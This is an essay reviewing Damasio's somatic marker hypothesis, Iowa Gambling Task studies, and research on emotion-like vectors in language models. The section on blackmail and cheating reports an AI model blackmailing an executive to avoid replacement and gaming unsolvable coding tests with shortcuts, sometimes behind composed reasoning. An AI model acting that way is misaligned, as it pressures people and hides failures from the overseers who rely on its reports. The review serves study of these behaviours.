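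She may notice the signal as a gut feeling, or it may influence her attention and her choice without her noticing. Either way, she can reject the loan without estimating the probability of every possible outcome, and save her reasoning for the options that remain. Damasio claims that emotion helps people reason but doesn't replace reasoning. Without markers, he argues, all the options look about equally good, so a person has to reason through each one, which is slow and leads to mistakes.

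This would explain how EVR could discuss other people's dilemmas so well. He still knew the facts, including what usually happens to people who make certain choices. According to the hypothesis, he had lost the connection between those facts and his bodily responses.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara and Damasio's group then devised a card game that the patients would find difficult. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks. Every card wins the player some money, but some also carry a penalty, and the player learns the amounts only after turning the card over. The player can change decks at any time and does not know that the game ends after 100 cards.

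| Deck | Win per card | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, spread over five cards | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, on a single card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | $250, spread over five cards | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | $250, on a single card | +$250 |

On average, each card from A or B costs the player $25, and each card from C or D earns $25. At that rate, someone who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the whole loan.

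In the 1994 study, 44 healthy people played the game, along with seven patients with ventromedial damage (EVR and six others) and nine with damage to other parts of the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The nine patients with other damage did the same, although several of them had poor memories. The ventromedial patients kept returning to A and B. EVR did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and once more after six months, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

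Bechara and colleagues tested whether the ventromedial patients were unusually greedy for rewards or indifferent to losses, using a version of the game in which the penalties came at once and the rewards came later. The patients' choices depended more on the immediate penalties than on the later rewards, which neither trait would explain. In the ordinary game, they also avoided a deck for a few cards after a large loss, as healthy players did, but they went back to it sooner. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

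### Anticipation and knowledge

The group next measured skin conductance during the game. Healthy players' skin conductance rose in the few seconds before they took a card from A or B, and these rises became larger as the game went on. The ventromedial patients showed no rise before choosing, even though they reacted normally when they lost money. This fits the hypothesis well, because the patients still had the bodily response to a bad outcome, but it did not recur before their next choice.

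*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reports an experiment in which ten healthy people and six ventromedial patients played the game. The researchers stopped them after 20 cards, and again after every ten, to ask what they thought was going on. The healthy players typically reported a hunch about the decks at around card 50, and by around card 80 most could explain why A and B were bad. But before they reported any hunch, they had already begun to prefer the good decks and to sweat when they were about to choose from a bad one. Three of them could never explain the game but still chose well. Some of the patients worked out which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from them and never developed the anticipatory sweating.

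The study therefore claimed that unconscious bodily signals guide healthy people before they know what to do, and that knowing what to do is not enough for people who lack those signals.

### What the players knew

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged the claim about healthy people. They suspected that open questions such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" had missed much of what the players knew, since someone with a tentative idea may not mention it. They asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. This second group rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and said which deck they would pick if they had to stay with one.

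Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Early in the game the $100 decks have the best results, so picking them is sensible given what the player has seen. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from either of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far.

Maia and McClelland began questioning the students after only 20 cards, and every time they asked, most could identify one of their two best decks. Nearly all of those who were choosing well could also describe wins and losses that would justify their choice. If anything, the students' answers were better than their play. Students who got the original questions reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997, so the difference probably came from the questions rather than the students. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the 1997 players showed no statistically significant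 preference for the good decks before they had any hunch.

These results undermine the evidence that people choose well before they know why. But as Maia and McClelland said, the results do not show that conscious knowledge caused the good choices. People might have conscious knowledge of the decks while something else guides their choices.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory was about whether an emotional signal is present, not how much a player knows. They emphasised the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them. If healthy players sweated merely because they knew which decks were bad, these patients should have sweated too.

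Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the injury could disconnect knowledge from both behaviour and bodily responses. In that case, the missing sweat response would be another symptom of the injury, not the cause of the bad choices. The patients' results are compatible with either account.

The meaning of the sweating is also unclear. In the original game, the bad decks had the biggest swings between winning and losing. Tomb and colleagues (2002) rearranged the game so that the good decks had the biggest swings, and players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which they still preferred. So the sweating may reflect only how much money could be won or lost. Damasio's group suggested that it signalled something good in the new version and something bad in the old one. That is possible, but if sweating increases in both cases, a player cannot use it alone to decide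 whether to take a card. Maia and McClelland noted that the group had not identified any other bodily signal that a player could use to decide.

### Were the patients blind to the future?

Maia and McClelland found another problem with the idea that ventromedial patients ignore the future. In the gambling task, players see each card's result immediately. A player who cared only about the next card should still avoid decks A and B, because a card from either deck loses $25 on average.

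The order of the cards suggests another explanation. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) prints the schedule, in which the first penalty in deck B comes on the ninth card. After eight cards from that deck a player is $800 ahead, and then the ninth wins $100 but loses $1,250. To play well, the player has to drop a habit that has been winning money, and the patients may find this hard.

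Psychologists call this ability reversal learning. Rolls and colleagues tested it in 1994 in patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes. The patients saw one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen, and touching one pattern won a point while touching the other lost one. When the researchers swapped the patterns, the patients could say that the rule had changed, but they did not change their behaviour. Fellows and Farah found in 2003 that patients whose damage was restricted to the ventromedial area also learned the first rule normally but had trouble with the reversal.

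Fellows and Farah then changed the order of the cards in the gambling task so that decks A and B no longer looked good at the start. The patients with ventromedial damage now played about as well as healthy people. This is a serious problem for Damasio's interpretation, because players still had to make decisions by learning from a long series of uncertain wins and losses, which is the kind of decision markers were supposed to make possible.

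Bechara and colleagues argued that reversal learning itself depends on somatic markers, because a person needs a signal to stop in order to give up a rewarding habit, and they take this signal to be emotional. They added that many ventromedial patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which also requires people to give up a rule that used to work. That result is a good reason to doubt that a general problem with reversal explains everything. But their first argument protects the hypothesis by narrowing it. If the patients can learn which decks are good when they don't have to overcome a false start, then people need markers to stop a rewarding habit, but not to evaluate options in general.

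Researchers also cannot tell from a poor score which ability a patient lacks. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up on the side of the frontal lobe, also do badly on the task. Damasio's group accepts this finding and attributes these patients' poor scores to problems with working memory and other cognitive processes.

Even healthy people may not choose decks by their long-run results. In deck C, five of the first ten cards carry a $50 penalty, but this only cancels the card's winnings, so the player never sees a loss. Chiu and Lin nearly doubled the amounts so that these cards became visible losses, while keeping each deck's long-run result the same. Their 48 students played twice and both times preferred decks B and D, which win on nine cards out of ten, to A and C, which win on five. The long-run result had no significant effect on their choices.

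The altered amounts might have made the game harder to learn, but the original version has a similar problem. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite an earlier review in which participants in 13 of 17 studies chose the bad deck B as often as the good deck D. They also report that a simple rule, staying with a deck after a win and leaving after a loss, predicts choices better than one well-known model in which players gradually learn what to expect from each deck. The 1994 patients still played differently from healthy people, but the task is a weaker measure of foresight than Damasio's group believed.

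### How much does the body contribute?

In 2006 Dunn, Lawrence and Tim Dalgleish reviewed the evidence for the whole hypothesis. They argued that players could work out the pattern of wins and losses by reasoning, that the skin conductance results were ambiguous, and that little evidence showed that feedback from the body causes good decisions. They concluded that the hypothesis was elegant but needed more support.

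The most direct way to check the role of bodily feedback is to test people who lack much of it. North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the gambling task to people with injuries high in the spinal cord, which block many of the signals from the body to the brain, and found that they did no worse than uninjured people. Heims and colleagues (2004) found no impairment in people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. They cannot produce normal bodily reactions to a risky choice.

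Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that a spinal injury spares the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem. They can also appeal to the as-if loop. Autonomic failure usually begins in middle age or later, so a patient's brain has had decades to learn what a racing heart feels like and could reproduce the pattern even if the heart doesn't race.

Damasio's theory included the as-if loop before anyone ran these tests, so he did not invent it to explain away their results. But it does make the theory harder to refute. If the patients had failed the task, that would have supported the body loop, and their success is compatible with the as-if loop. To test the as-if loop fairly, researchers would need to identify its activity in the brain without relying on the choices it is supposed to explain, then check whether people choose worse when something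 interrupts it.

In *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, the philosophers Linquist and Bartol treat the somatic marker hypothesis as a proposed mechanism for a broader finding that research on ventromedial patients suggests, namely that emotion plays a key role in practical decisions. The broader finding is better supported. In *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, Verweij, Senior and colleagues (2015), who are sympathetic to Damasio, report near agreement among neuroscientists that emotions at least limit and bias people's social decisions, and that emotion and cognition are closely intertwined in the brain. A neuroscientist could accept all of that and still doubt that the signals come from the body or from a copy of its state.

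Emotional signals do not always help, as Damasio's group has acknowledged. In an experiment the group helped run, people could repeatedly invest a dollar on a coin toss. A win paid $2.50, so investing was the better choice in every round. After winning or losing a round, healthy people became more reluctant to invest in the next one. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion were less affected by the previous toss, kept investing and earned more money.

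### Homeostatic feelings and the brainstem

Damasio later moved from decisions to consciousness. His 2026 book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, argues that consciousness begins with what he calls homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being. An animal senses through these feelings how well its body is regulating itself. *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, Cooperman's (2026) review of the book, explains that such feelings have to be conscious because otherwise we could not act on them. A feeling of hunger is also always somebody's hunger, and Damasio thinks the sense of being a self grows from this ownership.

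Damasio places the source of consciousness in the brainstem, which receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut through the vagus nerve and other signals through the spinal cord. When a person runs short of oxygen, for example, the brainstem detects the shortage, and the person becomes agitated and gasps for air. Damasio recalls in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) that his friend Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, insisted that consciousness must come from the cerebral cortex.

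His main evidence again comes from patients. He says that every patient his group investigated with complete loss of consciousness had damage to the brainstem and not to the cortex. Large injuries to the cortex can impair consciousness, but in his experience they do not abolish it in the same way.

This shows that people need a working brainstem to be conscious, but not that consciousness arises from the feelings the brainstem helps to produce. The brainstem also contains cells that keep the rest of the brain awake, so damage to it could end consciousness by shutting down the cortex. The most informative patient would be someone who was awake but had lost every homeostatic feeling, though brainstem injuries are rarely that selective. If that person still saw colours and heard music, that would be strong evidence against Damasio's theory.

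Some of the disagreement is about what "consciousness" means. Damasio told Nautilus that consciousness is about knowing that you are an individual, and that someone with brainstem damage can have a mind that does not belong to anyone. Many philosophers use the word for any experience, even seeing a red patch. They could agree that the sense of being a particular individual depends on bodily feelings and still deny that every experience does.

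Damasio says that bacteria regulate themselves and are even intelligent in a sense, but that they have no nervous system and so cannot represent the state of their own bodies. On his account, they are alive but not conscious, and a bacterium swimming toward sugar feels nothing. His theory therefore gives no reason to deny that the bacterium has minimal agency, or to think that minimal agency requires consciousness. But he also holds that only a conscious being can care about anything. If he is right, and if agents need goals that matter to them, as Tom Cochrane argues, then at least the kind of agency Cochrane has in mind requires consciousness.

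### What Damasio says about machines

Damasio's remarks on AI follow from this theory. He writes in the book, as quoted by Cooperman, that language models have no body and so cannot have homeostatic feelings, and that artificial minds "have nothing to lose". He told Nautilus that robots do not get hungry or thirsty and that a computer is in no danger of dying as long as it has electricity.

The interviewer asked Damasio whether a body might make an AI system vulnerable enough to become conscious. "Yes, it could develop consciousness, but not like our consciousness," he answered. He agreed that a robot is vulnerable in that someone can unplug it or take an axe to it. But a living body is born, grows, declines and dies, whereas he thinks a robot switches on and off and otherwise keeps working the same way. When asked, he said that engineers could program a robot to decay. *Why Consciousness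 Needs a Body* (Shermer, 2026), the summary of a podcast interview in October, likewise says that Damasio leaves room for a form of machine consciousness fundamentally different from ours.

Damasio does not argue that machines can never be conscious, and he has helped propose building robots with vulnerable bodies. But his contrast between decline and an on-off switch is not quite right, because real robots also wear out as their batteries weaken and their joints loosen. A better contrast would be that an animal feels its decline as bad and tries to do something about it, while an ordinary robot with a worn joint does neither. Programmed decay would therefore not be enough, since a robot could decay as programmed without feeling it as bad.

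### From human brains to other agents

Someone might use Damasio's early work to argue that AI agents cannot really choose. On this argument, people without normal emotional signals make bad decisions, so decisions require emotion. Since AI agents have no emotions, they do not make decisions.

Damasio's patients still made choices, even though they chose badly. If someone had asked EVR why he took a card from deck B, he could have said that it paid $100. He was therefore acting intentionally by Anscombe's test, and he had a desire and a belief that explained what he did, as Davidson's test requires. Damasio himself describes such patients as acting, for example by making plans and getting involved with the wrong people. The studies could show at most that emotional signals help a person to decide well.

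These patients still had emotions. They sweated when they lost money, and they avoided a deck for a while after a large penalty. Their injuries seem to have disrupted one use of emotion and left others intact, so we cannot infer from the studies how a person with no emotions would behave. Such a person might do nothing, having no reason to prefer one thing to another. That would be a better argument for tying agency to emotion, but these experiments did not test it.

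Applying Damasio's findings about people to other kinds of agent requires a further inference. People with damage to the balance organs of the inner ear stagger because humans rely on signals from those organs to stay upright, but a drone keeps level with a gyroscope. Similarly, human decisions may rely on bodily signals because, roughly as Damasio suggests, evolution adapted a system for staying alive so that it also guides choices about friends and investments. A system with a different history might make those choices by other means.

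A somatic marker gives a possible outcome a value, learned from experience, so that the agent can discard bad options quickly. A chess program does something similar when it gives a position a low score and stops examining the moves that lead there. Verweij and colleagues adopt the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's definition of emotion as the process by which the brain works out the value of a stimulus. If we drop the word "brain" from that definition, the chess program has something close to an emotion, and it is much easier to accept that every agent needs emotion. That claim is far more interesting if emotion has to involve a body, as it usually does for Damasio, but his experiments give little support for this version of it.

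Behaviour alone would not show whether a machine had anything like a marker. Researchers have given language models the gambling task, but a model could prefer decks C and D because it had kept a running total, or because its training data described the experiment.

Someone who defends the link between emotion and agency can still argue that a chess program's score is not a value *for the program*, because nothing is good or bad for it. This is a serious argument about what makes outcomes matter to a being, but we can't settle it with the card game, in which EVR lost play money.

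## Do language models have anything that works like emotion?

A chatbot may say that it is sorry about a mistake or excited about a user's project. People often write such things, so a model trained on their writing could produce the same words without any state resembling an emotion. Better evidence would be a state inside the model that arises where a person would have the emotion and affects the model's behaviour much as the emotion would affect the person's. Such a state is called a functional emotion, a term that leaves open whether the model feels anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to the use of "memory" for computers. A person experiences remembering, but a laptop has memory because it stores information and retrieves it later.

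### Finding the emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for functional emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, using 171 emotion words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories, twelve on each of 100 topics.

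The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which at each layer of the network is a long list of numbers, or vector. Let *h*(*e*) be the average activity over the stories about emotion *e*, leaving out the first 49 small pieces of text in each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet. Let *h* be the average over all the emotions. The emotion vector is then

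*v*(*e*) = *h*(*e*) − *h*

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation they found in emotionally neutral text.

They then measured how active each vector was while the model read other text. In one test, a user says they have taken a certain dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number in the prompt changed, so the vectors were responding to what the number meant, not to emotional words.

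The vectors also differ mainly in roughly how pleasant the emotion is, and their positions on this scale had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because simple models of word meaning might produce a similar arrangement. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a correlation of 0.72 in a Google model that had no assistant training. Even that model's starting numbers for each word, before it takes any context into account, gave a correlation of 0.48. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two other models. The arrangement therefore shows that models learn how emotions are related, which they need to do to predict human writing, but it does not show that the vectors affect what a model does.

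### Steering preferences

To test that, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer. They used every pair in both orders, which makes 4,032 questions. From the answers they gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that an activity rated *R*₁ beats one rated *R*₂ is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

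Two activities with equal ratings are equally likely to win a comparison, and an activity rated 400 points above another should win about ten times in eleven. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

The researchers next asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors as it processed the description. An activity's Elo score tended to be higher when the "blissful" vector was more active (a correlation of 0.71) and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

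Something else, such as whether an activity is harmful, could affect both the vectors and the preferences. To test whether the vectors themselves affected preferences, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. They steered the model as it read half of the activities but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the formula above, an activity that had an even chance against a rival would win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had gone with stronger preferences also raised preferences more when added (*r* = 0.85).

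So the vectors can change the model's preferences. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much they ordinarily do so, because the added vector was half as large as the model's typical activity. The preferences were also hypothetical, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models' rankings of imaginary outcomes had little effect on how well the models worked. The effects of steering on what a model does are better evidence.

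### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The model reads that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and that steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

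Without steering, the "desperate" vector was already active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again when the model, with seven minutes left, reasoned about its own situation and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal once the model went back to ordinary emails.

Other emotions also affected the model's behaviour. A moderate amount of "anger" made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also made blackmail more common, as though the model had been hesitating. The bad behaviour differed with the emotion, as it might in a person. This pattern would be less likely if the vectors merely disrupted the model's training, though that might also produce more bad behaviour.

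The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would work only on the test cases, and fell when the shortcut passed. Steering the model toward "desperate" made cheating more common, and steering it toward "calm" made cheating less common. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026), a later paper on emotional memory, reports that the increase from "desperate" steering was fourteen-fold.

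When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more, often with outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. A developer who read only her coding agent's notes could miss the state that was causing it to cheat. She would still get bad code even if the model were only playing a desperate character, as the role-play objection suggests.

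### An emotion or a concept of one?

Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state that belongs to it. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. If Claude writes a story about a frightened sailor, the "afraid" vector tracks the sailor, and may go back to tracking Claude when the story ends. In a conversation, the vectors at the start of Claude's reply predicted the reply's tone well (0.87) but had almost no correlation with those at the end of the user's message (0.11).

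A person's fear usually outlasts the sentence that caused it. A language model can use its own earlier processing at every step, so it might retain information about how the assistant "felt" ten lines ago without any continuous activity, much as a diary can record a mood that has passed. Sofroniew and colleagues leave this possibility open.

Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, think Claude's emotion vectors are concepts of emotions and not functional emotions. They argue that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how a person deals with it. A frightened person's attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their body prepares to act. The vectors do some of the interpreting, but Goldenberg and Gross see no sign of the reorganisation. Each step of the model's processing has the same fixed structure whatever vector is active, so they think an emotion vector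 influences the output just as any other feature of the context would. Their account of emotion does not require a body. They say a crowd facing a common threat can show collective fear if its attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

They also object that each emotion has one consistent vector in Claude, whereas brain imaging has not found a consistent signature for each emotion in people. This objection is weaker because the researchers obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, which gives a single vector however much the individual cases vary.

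The point about reorganisation is stronger, but a single step may be the wrong place to look for reorganisation. Over the thousands of steps in an agent's work, its attention could narrow in the ordinary sense. It might open fewer files, stop considering alternatives or settle on a fix sooner. The shift from honest attempts to cheating is arguably a change of this kind, though the researchers did not set out to measure one.

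*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tests whether a pleasant or unpleasant state can outlast its cause. A model stores intermediate results for each piece of text it reads, so that later steps can use them. Berg and Kaiser had models write short descriptions of two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the same text through the model again, adding a positive or negative vector only during the passages about one zone. Afterward, they stopped adding the vector and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

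The words were the same every time, so only the stored results could change the model's choice. In five of the seven models, the positive vector reliably made the model favour the zone, the negative vector made it avoid the zone, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Random vectors had much less effect. A state can therefore affect a later choice even if the state has ended and left no sign in the text.

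But the effect was about as large when the steered passages described somebody else's visit. The model seems to have stored something like "this is a good place" rather than "I felt good there". Similarly, a person can avoid a restaurant because of a bad review without having had a bad meal there.

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of one model from different stages of training. The effect was almost absent in the version trained only to predict text, and appeared mainly when the developers trained the model to give answers that people prefer. Hollowell's model had a map of emotions without this training. Together, these results suggest that a model learns what emotions are from human writing, and that later training connects this knowledge to its choices.

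### The gambling task

None of these experiments tested whether a model needs anything like an emotion to decide well. Damasio's group had used the Iowa Gambling Task to study that question in people. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the task to five leading models of the time and 120 people. They replaced the four decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs, but two chests still had larger rewards and lost points in the long run. Each game lasted 80 rounds.

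All five models did better than the people, by an average of 1.1 standard deviations for GPT-4o and up to 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1. In the last ten rounds, people chose the two good chests 62 per cent of the time, GPT-4o chose them 71 per cent of the time, and the other four models chose them more than 95 per cent of the time.

The people chose the two good chests about equally often, but most of the models clearly preferred one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 88 per cent of its last choices from the chest with rare penalties, while OpenAI's o4-mini took 80 per cent from the one with frequent small penalties. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties come. Since some models preferred the chest with rare penalties and others the one with frequent penalties, a simpler explanation may be that each model found a good chest and kept choosing it.

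The comparison was not quite fair to the people. Before each choice, the model received a complete list of its earlier choices, rewards and penalties in the prompt, and wrote out its reasons. The people saw the score for each round and their total, and had to remember the rest. A model could do well by working out an average for each chest, as a person with written notes could.

### An artificial somatic marker

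Glover tried to give Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, something closer to what Damasio's patients had lost. As the model read about an experience, Glover recorded the features of its internal activity that were typical of emotional text. When a similar situation came up later, Glover added the most distinctive of those features back into the model's activity. This "echo" stands in for the somatic marker.

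The decision was much simpler than the gambling task. The model had to choose once between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been hurt, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. It also had to overcome a tendency to pick whatever was blue and whatever came first. Each run included a written summary of what had happened before, the echo, both or neither.

| What the model received | Glover's comparison | Good choices |
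|---|---|---|
| Neither | A person with amnesia | 20% |
| Echo only | None in people | 22% |
| Written summary only | A patient with ventromedial damage | 52% |
| Summary and echo | A healthy person | 80% |

The pattern looks very much like the one in Damasio's theory, in which a patient without the marker can know the facts and still choose badly. The difference between 52 and 80 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, although each group had only 40 valid answers.

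The echo's benefit depended on which path came first. When the blue path came first, the model made good choices 10 per cent of the time with the summary alone and 70 per cent of the time with the summary and the echo. Since each order supplied half of the answers, the totals imply that when the red path came first, the figures were about 95 per cent without the echo and 90 per cent with it. So the echo helped only where the model had to overcome both of its habits. This resembles the narrower reading of Damasio's evidence, that markers help people only when they have to give up a tempting choice.

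There are also reasons to doubt that the echo worked as an emotion. Glover tried a range of strengths and used the one at which good choices suddenly became common. At that strength, about half of the responses turned into unrelated stories. Perhaps any disturbance of the right size would have weakened the model's habits and let the written summary take effect. Adding a random vector of the same strength would test this.

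### Moods and reported feelings

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on the full 100-card gambling task. They ran each model as three kinds of agent. One received a record of past results, one also wrote out its reasoning, and one wrote short lessons to itself and reread them. Before the game, the researchers had the model imagine a scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. They repeated each combination with 18 random sequences.

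In people, mood affects how quickly players learn the task. In the agents, the induced emotions had no significant effect on average. Anger had an effect in a few combinations of agent and model, but the effect varied. It made a simple agent built on Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about eleven rounds earlier, but made the same kind of agent built on GPT-oss-20b settle later. Among agents that wrote lessons to themselves, anger made those built on GPT-oss-20b less likely to recover from a bad start. Settling early is the sort of narrowing that Goldenberg and Gross wanted to see, but it did not reliably lead to worse scores.

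This result is compatible with the steering experiments. The scene appeared only once, before the first card. If emotion vectors mostly follow the current text, the scene's influence could have faded as the prompt filled up with wins and losses. Steering, by contrast, keeps the vector active while the model decides.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked whether the feelings that models report are connected to their choices. Ten models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. They also chose between gambles and sure amounts. Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with the formula

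rating = *β* × *x*^*ρ*

where *x* is the amount of money, *β* sets the overall size of the ratings, and *ρ* says how quickly they grow. Gains and losses had separate values of both.

When the nine assistant models rated one amount at a time, *ρ* was between 0.01 and 0.37. If *ρ* is 0.2, doubling the prize increases reported happiness by only 15 per cent. Eight of the nine generally rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, gave the largest gains about +50 and the largest losses about −25. People doing the same task had rated gains and losses about equally strongly.

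Two of the models also rated all the amounts together in one prompt, and *ρ* then rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so doubling the money nearly doubled the reported feeling. The models seem to have worked out a suitable number for £5 from whatever they could compare it with, rather than reporting a fixed feeling about it. People's ratings also depend on what they can compare.

The preference for gains largely disappeared when the models made choices. A formula based on a model's reported feelings did not reliably predict its choices better than one based on the money alone. A somatic marker has to influence choices, so these reported feelings are poor candidates for one. The vectors inside Claude are better candidates, because changing them changed its behavior. The two findings are compatible, since a model's answer to a question about its feelings may not describe the states that influence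 it.

### Are bodily signals necessary?

Language models performed well on the gambling task, learning to choose the good decks. They have no heartbeat, no sweating palms and no brain areas that map a body, so they had neither of the routes by which Damasio thinks a marker can act. Bodily signals are therefore not necessary for learning to choose the good decks.

One reply is that the models may not have learned from playing, because the task and its solution appear in hundreds of papers that could be in their training text. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by turning the decks into chests, changing the payoffs and varying the order of the options. But they kept four options, a loan of 2,000 points and the rule that the options with the biggest rewards are bad in the long run. A model that recognised the game could make a good guess at the start about which chests to avoid. To check,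 researchers could make the chests with the biggest rewards the best ones in the long run and see whether models still avoid them.

The argument still holds despite this reply, because it does not depend on language models. Li and colleagues also ran two standard strategies for choosing under uncertainty. One of them usually takes the option with the best results so far and occasionally tries another at random. A program like this is a few lines long and uses no text about psychology, yet the two strategies set the near-optimal standard that the best language models approached. This makes the conclusion secure but less interesting, since hardly anyone doubted that a machine could keep track of which choices had worked best.

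The conclusion is also only about the task, and people may still depend on bodily signals to do it. Li and colleagues found that the models learned differently from people. In their analysis, a reward of 100 points counted about 1.9 times as much as a reward of 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 1.25 times as much for the average person. The models also made more use of results from many rounds earlier. These differences do not weaken the argument, since a system without a body would need to learn in another way. But they do mean that we can learn little from the models' success about what had gone wrong in Damasio's patients.

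A system that manages without markers in one task may still need them in others. Damasio thought that markers help because reasoning through every option takes too long. With four chests and a written record of every result, there is little to reason through. EVR had trouble with work, money and friends, where nobody lists the options or scores each choice. An agent that runs a business for a year may need some quick way to discard bad ideas, but the evidence so far does not show that this would have to come from a body.

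Li and colleagues' second experiment better shows what the models might lack. A coin was in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet part of their points on the colour of its box. People bet little when the split was six to four and much more when it was nine to one. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90 per cent of their points whatever the odds. They got the highest scores, because the points went back to 100 every eight rounds and the best strategy on average was to bet as much as possible. Someone who bet their savings as the models did would soon be ruined. People's caution lowered their scores in the game, but it would make sense for anyone who had to live with the losses.

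The most serious reply is that a learned concept of fear is not a bodily need. Hunger drives an animal to restore something its body lacks. When the "afraid" vector rises because a user has taken too much Tylenol, the user is in danger, and nothing in the model needs restoring. Anthropic did find a case that concerns the model's own situation. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active as Claude noticed that it was using up the text it was allowed to process. According to Rust, Claude then reasoned that it had to be efficient. This is a useful response to a shortage, but the shortage threatens only the task.

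Another experiment by Berg and Kaiser comes closer to showing a need. They told a model, OLMo-2-32B, that they were making an "adjustment" to its internals, without saying what it did, and gave it tools to apply or remove such adjustments. The model did not seek out positive steering, but it regularly removed negative steering, more often when the steering was stronger and significantly more often than it removed random vectors. An animal that wants relief from pain behaves similarly. But the model had also seen what it wrote under the adjustment, so it may have been reacting to the gloomy text rather than to the state that produced it. Researchers could separate these explanations by hiding the text from the model before it decides.

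## Could a machine be built for which something is at stake?

Language models seem to have nothing to lose by a bad choice. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed building robots that would have something to lose. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals these were. They thought an intelligent machine should aim to preserve itself, as living things do, and discover its other goals by learning what helps it survive.

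Man and Damasio recommended soft materials, because a robot that is hard to damage has little use for feelings. A soft robot with sensors in its skin could detect a cut that threatened its inner parts and start to repair it, according to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. It could also learn to connect what it saw and heard with its own condition. They hoped such a robot would invent its own ways of staying safe, so engineers would not have to foresee every danger.

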